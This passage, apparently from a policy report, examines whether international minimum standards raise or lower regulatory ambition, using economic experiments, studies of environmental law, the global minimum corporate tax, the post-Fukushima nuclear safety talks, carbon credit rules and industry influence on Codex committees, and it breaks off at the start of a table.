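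The two kinds of minimum did about equally well at first. The non-binding groups scored 49 percent in the first sequence and the binding groups 42, but by the last sequence the non-binding groups scored about 30 and the binding groups about 55. Alt and colleagues attribute this to how players reacted to broken agreements. For each player who contributed less than the agreed minimum, the minimum for the next sequence was about 8 points lower, and the other players also contributed less relative to it. Most of the decline came from players who had initially kept to the agreement. Many people are conditional cooperators, meaning they contribute willingly as long as others do, and the non-binding minimum made it clear to them who had fallen short.

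In Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, by contrast, a non-binding uniform minimum did better than the other kinds of agreement, even when those were binding. One reason may be that they reshuffled their groups after every round, while Alt and colleagues kept theirs together, so players who felt cheated could respond to the people responsible. Governments, and companies that sign voluntary AI pledges, deal with the same partners for years, so the groups that stayed together are the closer comparison. Even in the reshuffled groups, players under the non-binding minimum promised 78 percent of the best level but contributed 52 percent. Making the agreement binding raised contributions by 31 points under the uniform minimum, but by only 11 to 14 points under the other two kinds of agreement.

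### Contributions above the minimum

Critics also fear that those who would have done more than the minimum will do less once it exists, which economists call crowding out. In *The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good*, Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál (2025) looked for this effect by letting people spend part of their money from the experiment on offsetting carbon emissions. Participants first chose freely how much to spend, then chose again with a required minimum of 10 percent and with one of 30 percent. They knew that the two other members of their group would see their photograph next to the amount they gave.

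The 10 percent minimum reduced total giving and the 30 percent minimum increased it. Under both, people who had been giving more than the minimum cut back, while those who had been giving less raised their giving only to the minimum. A low minimum can reduce the total because many people are already above it and the rest need to give only a little more. For example, if five people give 5 units each and five give 40, the total is 225. If any minimum makes the generous five cut back to 33 each, a minimum of 10 lowers the total to 215, while a minimum of 30 raises it to 315.

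Abraham and colleagues suspect that pessimism was partly to blame. The more generous participants expected the others to cut back more than the others actually did, and people who expected less of others gave less themselves. Letting groups vote on the minimum made no material difference. The researchers compared each person's giving with her own earlier, free choice, and giving often drops when people decide repeatedly, so some of the fall may have happened without a minimum. That would not explain why the higher minimum did better than the lower one.

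The level of the minimum also mattered in other experiments. *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level* (Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues, 2016) unexpectedly found much more crowding out under a low minimum than under a relatively high one in a public-goods game. According to Abraham and colleagues, the low minimum, 10 percent of each player's money, did not raise total contributions, while the high one, 35 percent, did. Two further experiments with minimums of 25 or 30 percent found small gains. Crowding out is not inevitable. In the binding groups of Alt and colleagues, players' first contributions were about 12 points above the minimum, and that margin stayed fairly stable throughout the experiment. Those players had proposed the minimum themselves and could see that nobody was falling short of it.

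### A minimum wage that outlasted its removal

A minimum can also change what people regard as fair. Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006), in *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages*, set up a small labour market with 240 students in Zurich. In each session, six students acted as firms and eighteen as workers. Every period, the computer matched each firm with three workers, and the firm could offer them a wage. Before seeing the offer, each worker stated the lowest wage she would accept (her reservation wage). Workers without a job earned nothing, so a purely self-interested worker would accept almost any offer. Half of the sessions ran fifteen periods without a minimum wage and then fifteen with one, and the other half reversed the order.

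Workers' reservation wages, the lowest they would accept, rose once there was a minimum wage, and a substantial share of workers refused to work for exactly the minimum. Firms therefore had to pay more than the minimum. After the minimum ended, reservation wages fell somewhat but stayed well above those of workers who had never had a minimum, and firms continued to pay more. Falk and colleagues describe this as a kind of ratchet in workers' ideas of a fair wage. They think it may explain why American employers made little use of a rule that let them pay teenagers less than the minimum wage. In a survey of fast-food restaurants, 62 percent of the managers who did not use the rule believed that they could not attract qualified teenagers at the lower wage.

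The minimums affected people in different positions, which may be why this seems to contradict the evidence on crowding out. The minimum protected the workers and raised what they expected to receive. The people buying carbon offsets had to pay the minimum, and the generous ones paid less. A safety standard affects both kinds of people. Companies might treat the required level as enough, while their customers and workers come to see it as the least they are owed. None of these experiments tested the two groups together to see which reaction is stronger.

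### From students to states and firms

Participants in the Munich experiment earned about 20 euros on average, and nearly all the evidence in this section comes from students. Falk and colleagues give reasons not to dismiss such results. People still cared about fairness in experiments with stakes of up to three months' income, and representative samples in Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland behaved much like students. In the climate simulations, most of the student delegates' pledges came close to what the real governments had pledged. However, Abraham and colleagues cite research showing that behaviour in abstract public-goods games only weakly predicts what people give to reduce real emissions.

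The more serious gap is between individuals and organisations. A student who feels cheated can cut her contribution at once. A government has to consult ministries and voters, and a company answers to shareholders, so either may react more slowly or more calculatingly. The experiments are therefore more useful for comparing rules than for predicting amounts. A binding minimum that doubled contributions in a game would not necessarily double safety spending. But if a non-binding minimum breaks down among four people who can see what each has paid, it could easily break down among companies that cannot check one another's safety testing.

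The games also simplify the hazard, because the benefit usually depends on the total that players contribute. A generous player can therefore make up for a stingy one, which is not possible in a weakest-link problem such as containing a virus. Players also don't lose customers or factories to one another by contributing more, so these experiments cannot show how strongly competition would pull strict countries down towards a minimum.

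## Statistical studies of what countries do once a minimum exists

Records of the laws governments passed can fill part of that gap. Political scientists have compared environmental rules across countries and decades and find that the rules became much stricter as international agreements multiplied. They know much less about countries that were already above a minimum, where critics expect minimum standards to do harm.

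### Seventeen pollution limits

Holzinger and Sommerer (2011), in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, followed 17 environmental limits in 24 countries (21 in Europe, plus the United States, Japan and Mexico) from 1970 to 2005. The limits covered lead in petrol, car exhaust, emissions from large combustion plants (mostly power stations), metals in factory waste water, and recycling, among other things. The study recorded every change in the legal values themselves, whereas earlier researchers had mostly looked for a race to the bottom in investment figures or air quality, which depend on much besides the law.

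They counted 918 changes. In 865 of them (94 percent), a government tightened its limit or set one for the first time. In the other 53, a government loosened its limit. No government loosened a limit in the 1980s, and 37 of the 53 cases came in the 1990s.

Many of the 53 downward changes did not allow more pollution in practice. Sixteen concerned nitrogen oxides from cars. The legal limits rose because the EU had changed its test procedure and five countries had switched from the American test to the European one, and the tests measure differently. Most of the loosening for zinc and organic pollution in waste water came from Mexico and eastern Europe. Many eastern European governments had kept extremely strict limits for the sake of their reputation without enforcing them, and in the 1990s they adopted more realistic ones. Germany was the only western country with more than two downward changes,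 because it relaxed some ambitious recycling quotas.

The upward count needs a similar correction, because Holzinger and Sommerer treat a country's first limit as an upward move, however lax it is. That is reasonable, since a lax limit is better than none, but a first limit doesn't show that governments go on tightening their limits. Holzinger and Sommerer's later article in German, *Was verursacht die Aufwärtsspirale in der Umweltpolitik?* (2012), lists how many countries had each limit in selected years. Subtracting the 1970 figures from those for 2005 gives about 314 first-time limits, more than a third of the upward moves. The table separates them from later tightening. The split is approximate, because a country may have dropped a limit and brought it back.

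| Limits | First-time limits | Later tightening | Loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six product limits, all with an EU rule | 126 | 424 | 19 |
| Three limits for large combustion plants, with an EU rule from 1988 | 64 | 55 | 1 |
| Five limits for industrial waste water, with no EU rule | 70 | 40 | 23 |
| Motorway noise and two recycling targets | 54 | 32 | 10 |
| Total | 314 | 551 | 53 |

Even excluding first-time limits, governments tightened about ten times as often as they loosened, but the ratio varied widely. Limits on combustion plants and on waste water are both process standards, which competition is supposed to weaken. Governments almost never loosened the combustion limits, for which the EU had a common rule, but they loosened the waste-water limits, for which it had none, more than half as often as they tightened them. That fits the idea that a minimum prevents backsliding. But the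 waste-water figures include the eastern European governments that gave up limits they had never enforced, so the end of communism may explain the difference as much as the lack of an EU rule does.

Holzinger and Sommerer also recorded only the direction of each change, not its size, so a trivial adjustment counts as much as a near-ban. Their German article does give average levels. Between 1990 and 2005 the average limit for lead in petrol fell from 0.18 grams per litre to 0.01. The number of countries with a limit rose only from 23 to 24, so the fall came from countries tightening their limits. The average limit for zinc in waste water rose from 2.39 milligrams per litre to 3.39. Averages can mislead when many countries adopt a limit late. The average limit for dust from combustion plants loosened slightly over the same years, although hardly any government relaxed its own. This happened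 because the number of countries with a limit rose from 10 to 22, and the newcomers chose laxer limits.

### What went with the increases

To find out why limits tightened, Holzinger and Sommerer used regressions, which estimate how closely two things go together while holding other factors constant. Converted into a percentage, their main estimate is that EU members made about 40 percent more moves to stricter limits in a given year than non-members, though the data are consistent with anything from about 2 to 90 percent. For the years after 1990, the estimate is nearly 90 percent. Countries that joined more international environmental organisations and treaties also tightened their limits more often, again mainly after 1990.

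The trade variables explained much less. Countries that traded more relative to the size of their economies did not make more upward moves, even on product standards, where the California effect should have pushed them up. Foreign investment made no clear difference either. An index of freedom from trade barriers was associated with more upward moves over the whole period, but the link was weaker or absent in most of the finer breakdowns. In the 2012 version of the analysis, countries that depended more on trade tightened somewhat less often, particularly after 1990, though Holzinger and Sommerer point out that this does not mean they loosened their standards.

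Governments may worry about competition even if the trade variables in these studies look weak. Holzinger and Sommerer suggest that governments and companies that fear being undercut may seek a common rule before the undercutting starts, which they call a race to Brussels. If they are right, fear of competition would appear in the data as harmonisation, and the trade variables would look weak because the common rules had worked. They admit that their evidence for this motive is thin. One example is a large German carmaker that proposed making catalytic converters compulsory in the 1980s, on condition that the rule applied across the EU.

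They also looked at what countries were doing before the EU set six of the limits. Five years before the 1988 directive on large combustion plants, nine of the 24 countries, including Germany and Britain, already limited sulphur dioxide from such plants. A year before the directive, fourteen did. In most cases the average limit was also already getting stricter. So the EU was partly following a trend, much as Downs and colleagues suspected of the Montreal Protocol, although a binding rule may still have brought in governments that would otherwise have waited.

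The EU's rules can directly account for at most 58 percent of the upward moves. According to Sommerer's own count, which the German article cites, the other 42 percent were in countries outside the EU or on limits that the EU did not regulate. The EU's share is probably lower than 58 percent, since some members would have tightened their limits anyway.

### Similar policies, different limits

In *Environmental Policy Convergence*, Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008) asked whether the same 24 countries became more alike. They covered 40 policies, from car exhaust limits to forest protection, at ten-year intervals from 1970 to 2000. The average policy existed in 11 percent of the countries in 1970 and 78 percent in 2000. They also compared all 276 pairs of countries, scoring each pair on whether both had a policy, whether they used the same type of instrument and how close their numerical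 limits were. The average similarity rose from 4 percent to 56 percent.

Countries could have become more alike because strict ones loosened their policies, but policies generally became stricter. Countries also resembled each other much more in having a policy than in how strict it was. In 2000, pairs of countries scored 65 percent for similarity in which policies they had and 33 percent for their numerical limits. Among EU members, the score for numerical limits was 43 percent. If EU minimums had generally worked as ceilings, members' limits should have been more alike than that. This is a rough test, because the score also covers policies that the EU did not regulate, and missing limits lower it.

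Another measure covers only countries that already had a limit in 1990. Where a binding international rule existed, the spread of their limits (the standard deviation) shrank from 67 to 52 percent of the average during the 1990s, which still left large differences. Where none existed, it barely changed, going from 82 to 85 percent. The measure doesn't show how much of the narrowing came from lax countries tightening their limits and how much, if any, came from strict countries loosening theirs.

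Holzinger and colleagues estimate that the policies of two EU members converged by about 3 percentage points more per decade than those of other pairs of countries. The difference was nearly 8 points for policies with a binding rule, and there was no reliable difference for other policies. Trade between two countries again had no clear effect overall. Belonging to the same international organisations had a clear effect, even after allowing for binding rules, and the researchers attribute this to officials learning from one another. Hungary, for example, copied Germany's limits on heavy metals in waste water although the EU had set none.

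Knill, Sommerer and Holzinger's *Degree and direction of environmental policy convergence* gives more reason to think that binding minimums only partly explain why environmental policies spread. During the 1990s, the average adoption rate rose from 74 to 86 percent for policies with a binding rule and from 33 to 70 percent for policies without one. The EU had legislated on only three of the six policies that the paper identified as spreading late and fast. Adoption also varied among EU members, with Denmark and the Netherlands having 39 of the 40 policies by 2000 and Ireland having 26. The United States came last with 17, though Knill and colleagues note that this may be because American states make many environmental rules themselves, and the count covered only national ones.

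All these studies measure laws rather than pollution. Holzinger and colleagues warn that there may be a race to the bottom in enforcement even if there is none in legislation, because a lagging government can adopt a strict law to improve its reputation and then let factories ignore it. The unenforced limits in eastern Europe show that governments sometimes do this. A study that counts only legal changes would record adopting such a limit as progress and replacing it with a realistic one as a retreat.

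### Which countries join

Countries choose which agreements to join, and the resulting selection bias can make an agreement look more effective than it is. Suppose five countries already plan to cut a pollutant by 30 percent and five others by 10 percent. If only the first five sign a treaty, its members will cut 20 percentage points more than non-members, even if the treaty changes nobody's plans.

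Holzinger and colleagues concluded that the problem was not severe. They argue that shared environmental preferences are not why countries join the EU or the United Nations, though they could be why countries join a treaty on a single environmental issue. They also argue that governments with the same preferences may still adopt different policies, since each would like to leave the work to the others. In their analysis, they measured most of the explanatory factors at the start of each decade and the change in policies over that decade.

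These answers are stronger for the EU than for other treaties. A member state can seldom opt out of a directive once the EU has adopted it, so the states bound by each directive are not just those that wanted it. But a government that plans to tighten its rules can easily join a treaty first and pass the law later, and measuring membership at the start of the decade doesn't remove that bias.

The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 shows how large the bias can be. Sulphur dioxide from power stations and factories was drifting across Europe and falling as acid rain. Governments that joined the protocol promised to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. Together they cut emissions by more than half, but the protocol can't be credited with all of that. France was already replacing coal and oil with nuclear power, and its emissions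 had fallen by more than 30 percent by the time it signed. Britain refused to join, and its emissions also fell.

Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to separate the protocol's effect from the characteristics of the countries that ratified it. They found that those countries had cut their emissions significantly, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect. Willing governments could probably accept the 30 percent target because they expected to reach it. The finding doesn't mean that the target held anyone back.

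### Countries already above the minimum

None of the regressions tracks the countries that were already above a minimum when it took effect. If a common rule led a strict country to tighten its limit twice instead of four times, Holzinger and Sommerer's count would still include two upward moves. Individual cases, such as Germany's stricter rules for large combustion plants, show only that governments can stay above a minimum.

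Value-added tax (VAT) offers a simple way to check whether countries gather at a minimum, because each has one main rate that anyone can look up. Since 1993 EU members have had to charge a standard rate of at least 15 percent. Luxembourg raised its rate from 12 percent and Germany from 14 to meet the minimum. Higher rates did not drift down towards 15, as they should have if the minimum had also worked as a ceiling. Denmark charged 25 percent when the minimum took effect and still does, while France went from 18.6 to 20 percent. In 2025 standard rates in the EU ranged from 17 percent in Luxembourg to 27 percent in Hungary. Britain cut its rate to the 15 percent minimum in December 2008, to support spending during the financial crisis, but reversed the cut thirteen months later.

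The same check is possible wherever a minimum is a number, as with bank capital or the 15 percent minimum tax on multinational companies. However, governments had a strong reason of their own to keep VAT rates high, because they needed the revenue. A strict safety rule raises no money and may cost domestic companies a good deal. VAT is therefore an example of countries not gathering at a minimum, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat a minimum for safety.

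Perlman (2020), in *The Domestic Impact of International Standards*, tested the ceiling claim on rules that are closer to safety. She compared changes to American rules for agricultural chemicals between 1996 and 2015 with international standards. The main international limits on pesticides in food come from the Codex Alimentarius, a body in which governments agree on how much residue may remain on each crop. Codex limits are not binding minimums, since countries can set stricter or laxer ones, but American law puts some pressure on regulators to follow them. The Environmental Protection Agency must either adopt a Codex limit or publish its reasons for departing from it, according to its *Work Sharing, Harmonization, and Technical Assistance*.

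In 1991 *International Food Safety*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, compared American pesticide limits with those of Codex. Codex had over 3,300 limits, each for one pesticide on one food, and the United States had 8,500. About two-thirds of the Codex limits had no American equivalent or used a different definition, and fewer than half of the rest were numerically the same. So at most about one Codex limit in six clearly matched its American counterpart, which left plenty of room for the two systems to converge.

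Perlman found that international standards seemed to act as focal points, values that people settle on because they stand out, and drew rules towards both leniency and strictness. If Codex limits worked as ceilings, stricter American rules should have loosened towards them and laxer ones should have stayed where they were, but she found little evidence that this was the main pattern. Her finding goes against the strong version of the critics' claim, but not a weaker one, since some of the pull was towards leniency.

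The effect of a focal point depends heavily on how strict it is. The five countries in the earlier example have strictness levels of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, an average of 5.4. If each moved halfway towards a common standard of 4, the average would fall to 4.7. If each moved halfway towards a standard of 8, it would rise to 6.7. The country at 9 would relax its rules in both cases, but the gains elsewhere would be much larger in the second.

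The United States is also unusual because it has a large market and a regulator with its own scientists, who can explain why an American limit should differ. According to the EPA, many countries, especially developing ones, generally use the Codex limits as their national standards. This is an improvement for a country that had no limits of its own, but its law then includes any weakness in the Codex limits.

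## Negotiations in which the common level was bargained down

Records of negotiations sometimes show why governments settled on a particular common level, which counts of national laws cannot do. In three recent negotiations, on corporate tax, nuclear safety and carbon credits, the common rules ended up weaker than some participants wanted. The parties that blocked stronger rules included Ireland and the United States.

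### Reading a negotiating record

It helps to look at the opening proposals, what the parties dropped, who objected, and whether the others needed the objector's consent, though each of these can mislead.

Negotiators often open high because they expect to come down, so the distance between the first proposal and the final text exaggerates the loss. The parties' practice before the talks is a better baseline. Parties can also weaken a standard without changing its numerical limit, by adding exemptions or by keeping the wording but removing its legal force, so it helps to compare drafts line by line.

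Official records often omit the names of objectors because delegations have to approve those records. Journalists learn the names from diplomats who won't be quoted and who may have their own reasons for blaming someone. Hovi and Sprinz found that governments usually seek consensus even where the written rules allow a majority to go ahead.

Defenders of weak minimums argue that a low standard that everyone joins can work better than a high one that the main actors stay out of. The record of the talks isn't enough to test this argument, because it depends on whether the main actors stayed in and what they did under the standard.

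### The global minimum corporate tax

Governments spent decades cutting corporate tax to attract multinational companies. The average rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 32.2 percent in 2000 to 23.3 percent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters. The OECD then hosted talks among about 140 governments on a common minimum tax rate for large multinationals.

It is unclear whether the United States opened by asking for a global minimum of 21 percent, as the usual account has it, before settling for 15. In April 2021 the Biden administration proposed taxing American companies' foreign profits at 21 percent, up from an existing minimum of 10.5 percent (IFC Review). In *The Made In America Tax Plan* (2021), the US Treasury also proposed denying tax deductions for some payments to companies based in countries that stayed out of a global deal. Malay Mail (2021) reported that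 Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had proposed 21 percent as a global minimum that month, while The Japan Times (2021) described it as the rate meant for American firms. If the second description is right, the United States never gave up a global 21 percent, because it had never formally asked for one.

The Treasury went into the talks with a minimum tax rate of 15 percent rather than 21 percent. Its *READOUT* (2021) of the meetings, dated 20 May, records a proposal of "at least 15%", which American officials called a floor that the talks should push higher. Fortune (2021) saw the gap between the two figures as a sign of how difficult the talks were, with countries such as Ireland relying on low business taxes to attract investment. If so, the biggest concession came before any government had formally objected, and a record of objections would not show it.

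The OECD's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* of 1 July 2021 kept the words "at least 15%". By the end of August, 134 governments had agreed to it, but Ireland, whose corporate tax rate was 12.5%, had not. According to Euronews (2021), Ireland wanted the words "at least" removed and a guarantee that nobody would force it to go higher later.

Ireland got the first, and something close to the second. On 7 October the Irish finance minister, Paschal Donohoe, announced in *Statement by Minister Donohoe* that the minimum would be exactly 15 percent. He said that some countries had wanted more, and added, "I believe our position moderated those ambitions". He was defending a deal that his officials expected to cost up to €2 billion a year, so he had reason to play up what he had won. But the change in wording appears in the official texts. The European Commission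 also assured him that the EU law implementing the deal would not go beyond it. Ireland could keep its 12.5 percent rate for companies with revenues under €750 million.

Estonia joined the same day and Hungary the next. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2021) gives the final count as 136 countries. JOE.ie (2021) reported that Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka stayed out.

The parties also weakened the deal by changing how much profit companies can exclude from the minimum, which the headline rate doesn't show. The exclusion is proportional to a company's buildings, equipment and payroll. Under the July text, it was to be at least 5 percent of the value of those items, and at least 7.5 percent for the first five years. The October text set it at 8 percent of assets and 10 percent of payroll, with both falling to 5 percent over ten years.

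The OECD deal did not legally require Ireland's agreement. BreakingNews.ie (2021) reported that the holdouts could not block the changes, and the July statement left every government free not to adopt the rules. Donohoe warned that if Ireland stayed out, other countries would collect the tax that it didn't. But EU tax laws require unanimity, so even small low-tax states such as Ireland, Estonia and Hungary could each veto the law that would apply the minimum across the EU. Hungary used its veto to delay that law until December 2022.

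The outcome was only partly a lowest common denominator. The 15 percent minimum was well above the rates of the most reluctant members, 12.5 percent in Ireland and 9 percent in Hungary. They accepted a minimum above their own rates because the others would be bound too, as Underdal's law allows. Ireland did make a later increase less likely by getting the words "at least" dropped, since they would have left the figure open.

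Critics thought the 15 percent rate was too low to do much. The BEPS Monitoring Group, a network of tax specialists, objected that companies would still gain by moving profits out of countries that mostly charge 25 percent or more. A company that moves 100 of profit from a country charging 25 percent to one with no tax saves 25 if there is no minimum and 10 if the minimum is 15 percent. With a 21 percent minimum it would save 4. The agreed rate therefore removes three-fifths of the incentive to move profits, while 21 percent would have removed more than four-fifths.

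Events at first supported the defenders. The EU adopted the minimum unanimously in late 2022, and many more countries did so in 2023 and 2024 (Brookings, 2026). Low tax rates on large multinationals rose toward 15 percent. Ireland now charges them 15 percent and still charges smaller companies 12.5 percent. In 2025, Bermuda introduced its first corporate income tax, at 15 percent for large groups, and the United Arab Emirates introduced a 15 percent minimum for them.

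Countries with rates above the minimum have not drifted down toward it to a comparable degree. Britain raised its main rate from 19 to 25 percent in 2023, though it had announced the rise before the global deal, and Czechia went from 19 to 21 percent in 2024. Austria cut its rate from 25 to 23 percent, and Portugal has begun moving from 21 toward 17. Those cuts could be the start of a slide toward 15 percent, but governments were cutting corporate tax long before 2021, and a country at 23 or 25 percent is hardly using 15 as its target. As with VAT, governments also have a reason not to cut too far, because they need the revenue.

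The larger setback came from the United States, which had proposed the minimum. Congress never changed American law to match the deal, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that it had no force in the United States unless Congress acted, according to Taxes The Tax Magazine (2025). He also ordered the Treasury to prepare measures against countries whose taxes fell disproportionately on American companies. A year later, more than 145 countries agreed to exempt American companies from the 15 percent rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OECD deal excludes US companies from 15% global tax rate*. The exemption is partial, because a country can still charge its own 15 percent minimum on the profits that an American group earns there.

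So the low rate kept the low-tax states in the agreement but not the United States. A lower rate probably wouldn't have kept it in either, because the administration objected on sovereignty grounds to other countries' power to tax American companies' worldwide profits, and that objection would have applied equally at 10 percent. There is also little reason to think that a Congress unwilling to legislate for 15 percent would have accepted 21.

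### The Swiss proposal after Fukushima

In the nuclear case, the dispute was over whether safety rules should be legally binding, and there was no numerical limit to negotiate. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety commits its members to general safety principles and to reviewing one another's reports. After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Switzerland began to press for binding rules. Swissinfo's *Swiss back binding global nuclear safety rules* reported at the time that most countries preferred voluntary ones.

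In December 2013, Switzerland submitted an amendment that would have required new plants to be designed and built to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases "causing long-term off-site contamination". It added that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants". Applying them to existing plants would have been the expensive part, since most of the world's reactors were already running. The amendment's text is in the *Summary Report* (2015) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that serves as the treaty's secretariat.

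In spring 2014 two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the amendment, which did not imply support for it. The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and, the same day, concluded that consensus was impossible and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead.

The two texts differ in their aims and even more in how binding they are. For new plants, the Swiss text called for avoiding releases that cause long-term contamination off the site. The declaration calls only for mitigating such releases, and keeps the stronger word "avoiding" for releases that come early or are large enough to require long-term protective measures. For existing plants, the declaration calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The Swiss draft also left some leeway here, since it spoke of "appropriate" improvements.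 The declaration is weaker mainly because of its opening line, in which the parties adopt principles "to guide them, as appropriate". A government that ignores the declaration faces questions at the next review meeting, but it does not break a treaty it has ratified, as it would have by ignoring the amendment.

The official report lists who gave presentations and records that all sides made concessions, but it doesn't name anyone who objected. In Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, unnamed diplomats identify Russia and the United States as objectors. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI, blaming the lack of support from "major nuclear-energy producing countries". In *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, on ENSI's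 website, Wanner called the same result "a success for nuclear safety worldwide". The remark Bloomberg quotes fits the rest of the evidence better, since a government that has just lost an argument has good reason to praise the compromise.

The convention didn't require the objectors' consent. A conference must try for consensus, but if that fails it can adopt an amendment with the votes of two-thirds of all parties, which was 52 of 77. The delegations, however, had agreed beforehand to proceed by consensus, which gave each of them a veto. Supporters might not have had 52 votes anyway. Even if they had, the amendment would have bound only the parties that ratified it, and it would have taken effect only after three-quarters of all parties, or 58, had done so.

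The obstacle was the strongest parties, the United States and Russia. They had about 30 percent of the world's reactors between them, and nobody could bind them against their will. The Japan Times (2015) reported that opponents argued an amendment would stall in national parliaments. They were probably right, but the same objection applies to almost any treaty amendment.

Rafael Grossi, the Argentine ambassador who chaired the conference, made the defenders' case in his opening speech, arguing that a "two speed" system, in which only some countries were bound by stricter rules, would be a clear loss. That isn't obviously right, since a reactor that gets safer in Sweden is safer whatever happens in Russia. If only the EU countries and Switzerland had accepted the amendment, its binding rules would have covered a little under a third of the world's reactors. To achieve the same total reduction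 in risk, the rules would have had to cut the risk at each of those plants about three times as much as the declaration did at plants everywhere. That is quite possible if the declaration changed very little. Negotiators of the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention faced a similar choice between a firm text and American participation.

But EU countries were already bound by nearly the same objective. In July 2014 the EU had added it to its own nuclear safety directive, in full for new plants and as a reference point for improving old ones. A treaty amendment that only Europeans ratified would therefore have added little. Its value lay in binding the other countries, which were refusing it. On this reasoning, settling for the declaration gave up less than it seemed to, because the stronger alternative was never really available.

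The declaration may not have achieved much. In August 2015, six months after Vienna, the US nuclear regulator ended work on a rule that might have required filters on the emergency vents of reactors similar to those at Fukushima. Such filters are meant to reduce the kind of contamination Switzerland had in mind. The regulator did not consider the gain in safety large enough to justify a new rule, and the declaration's "reasonably practicable" wording allowed that decision. Keeping the United States in the convention gave other governments reports to review, but in this case it did not lead to a stricter rule. The American decision might have been the same under the Swiss text, which required "appropriate" improvements, but critics could then have cited a legal obligation.

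### Carbon credits

A carbon credit certifies that a project, such as planting a forest, has cut or removed a tonne of carbon dioxide. A company can buy credits to offset its emissions. A credit has value only if the reduction would not have happened anyway (additionality) and isn't later undone, for instance by a forest fire (permanence). More than ten large private schemes certify credits, each with its own criteria.

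*A “Conveyor Belt” From International Standards to Domestic Regulation* (Hale, Lecavalier and colleagues, 2026) compared how Brazil, China, the EU, Britain and the United States regulate these credits. It checked whether each had rules, mandatory or voluntary, on the quality of credits, on a central registry to prevent double counting, and on how companies may use credits in their claims. Brazil, China and the EU had mandatory rules on some of these points but not all. Britain and the United States had only voluntary guidance, although Britain does not let companies use outside credits in its compulsory emissions market.

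Not all five defer to private standards. Brazil's provisional rules accept credits from a wide range of schemes, including the UN's, which suits Brazil because it has many credits to sell. American guidance on trading contracts based on credits left the judgement of quality almost entirely to "industry-recognized" standards. Britain drew on two private bodies that set quality criteria for the whole market, but it also has its own codes for woodland and peatland. China and the EU wrote their own criteria and cite no private standard, though China's resemble the private ones. Commentators have criticised the EU's criteria for leaving it unclear whether two parties can claim the same reduction.

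The four questions fit this case poorly because there was no single negotiation. Nobody proposed a common level, so there was none to bargain down and no objector's consent was needed. A developer who found one scheme too strict could go to another. Hale and colleagues describe schemes competing to sell more credits and lowering their standards as a result, separately from any lobbying inside them. This is the Delaware effect among private rule-makers. Governments that accept every scheme then bring the weakest one's standards into their own rules. Carbon Pulse's *Fragmented carbon credit rules could let developers "shop around" for weaker safeguards* (2026) describes a June report with the same concern about permanence, where schemes differ in how they handle forests that later burn or are cut down.

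The pressure again came largely from powerful parties. Large multinational companies are the main buyers of credits, and Hale and colleagues think these companies shape the rules they are subject to. US officials issued their guidance mostly because industry wanted to know what counted as a good credit.

Supporters of a permissive approach can argue that it brings buyers and sellers into the market, and that governments can tighten the rules later. Some evidence for this comes from compulsory markets, where companies use credits to meet legal obligations. Arup and Zhang, who studied such markets in Europe, the United States and China, conclude that experience supports tighter control of credits than governments first chose. The EU stopped accepting international credits in its emissions market after 2020. But governments decide which credits count in compulsory markets, and nobody has that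 power in the voluntary market. In 2024 the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, one of the bodies Britain relied on, refused its quality label to credits issued under existing methods for renewable energy projects. That may lower their price, but their owners can still sell them.

Rules on climate disclosure, which require companies to report their emissions and climate risks, turned out differently. The leading international standards had merged into one, and Hale and colleagues found that Brazil, China, the EU and Britain all had mandatory rules covering its most demanding parts, even though a climate-policy index ranks Britain sixth and China 55th. The United States was the exception. Its securities regulator adopted a weaker rule in 2024 and stopped defending it in court the next year. The standard didn't prevent stricter rules, since the EU also required companies to report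 the harm they do, though investors pressed it to stay closer to the standard. When the EU and Canada later retreated, they delayed their rules and covered fewer companies but didn't change the content.

The comparison can't prove that a single standard caused the stricter rules. Reporting emissions is less demanding for a company than cutting them, and whatever led governments to support one disclosure standard may also have led them to adopt it. Governments agreed in late 2024 on how to run international carbon trading under the Paris Agreement, and Hale and colleagues see this as the start of a similar consolidation for credits. If their explanation is right, national rules on credits should become stricter as the competing standards merge, provided the surviving standard is strict.

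## Industry influence on the level and content of common standards

Companies have no vote in most international negotiations, but they can influence a common standard by sitting on the committees that draft it, by controlling the technical information the drafters need, or by lobbying for a single rule that displaces stricter ones. All of this can be legitimate, because a standard written without the companies' technical knowledge may be unworkable, but it is hard to tell when companies are contributing expertise and when they have captured the process. Much of the evidence comes from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN food-standards body whose pesticide limits Perlman compared with American ones.

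### Seats on Codex committees

Codex's 189 members are 188 countries and the EU. Committees of government delegates draft its standards and the full Commission adopts them, usually by consensus. Trade associations can register as observers, who may speak and send in comments but cannot vote. *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling* counts 225 observers, of which 140 represent industry and 13 represent the public interest. Governments also regularly invite company staff onto their delegations as technical advisers, according to *Who influences nutrition policy space using international trade and investment agreements*. A country has one vote however many people it brings, but these advisers may help decide how their country uses it.

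The Codex nutrition committee spent more than a decade revising its standard for follow-up formula, the milk products sold for children aged six months to three years. In *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation*, Silva, de Castro and colleagues (2022) counted who attended the committee's eleven meetings between 2009 and 2019. Of the 37 members that came to at least nine meetings, 30 brought someone from industry at least once. About 60 percent of the observer organisations were business associations.

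Some of the country averages that Silva and colleagues report are too high because they leave out years in which a country brought nobody from industry. The table shows five of them recalculated.

| Country | Industry share of delegation, as reported (%) | Industry share over all meetings attended (%) |
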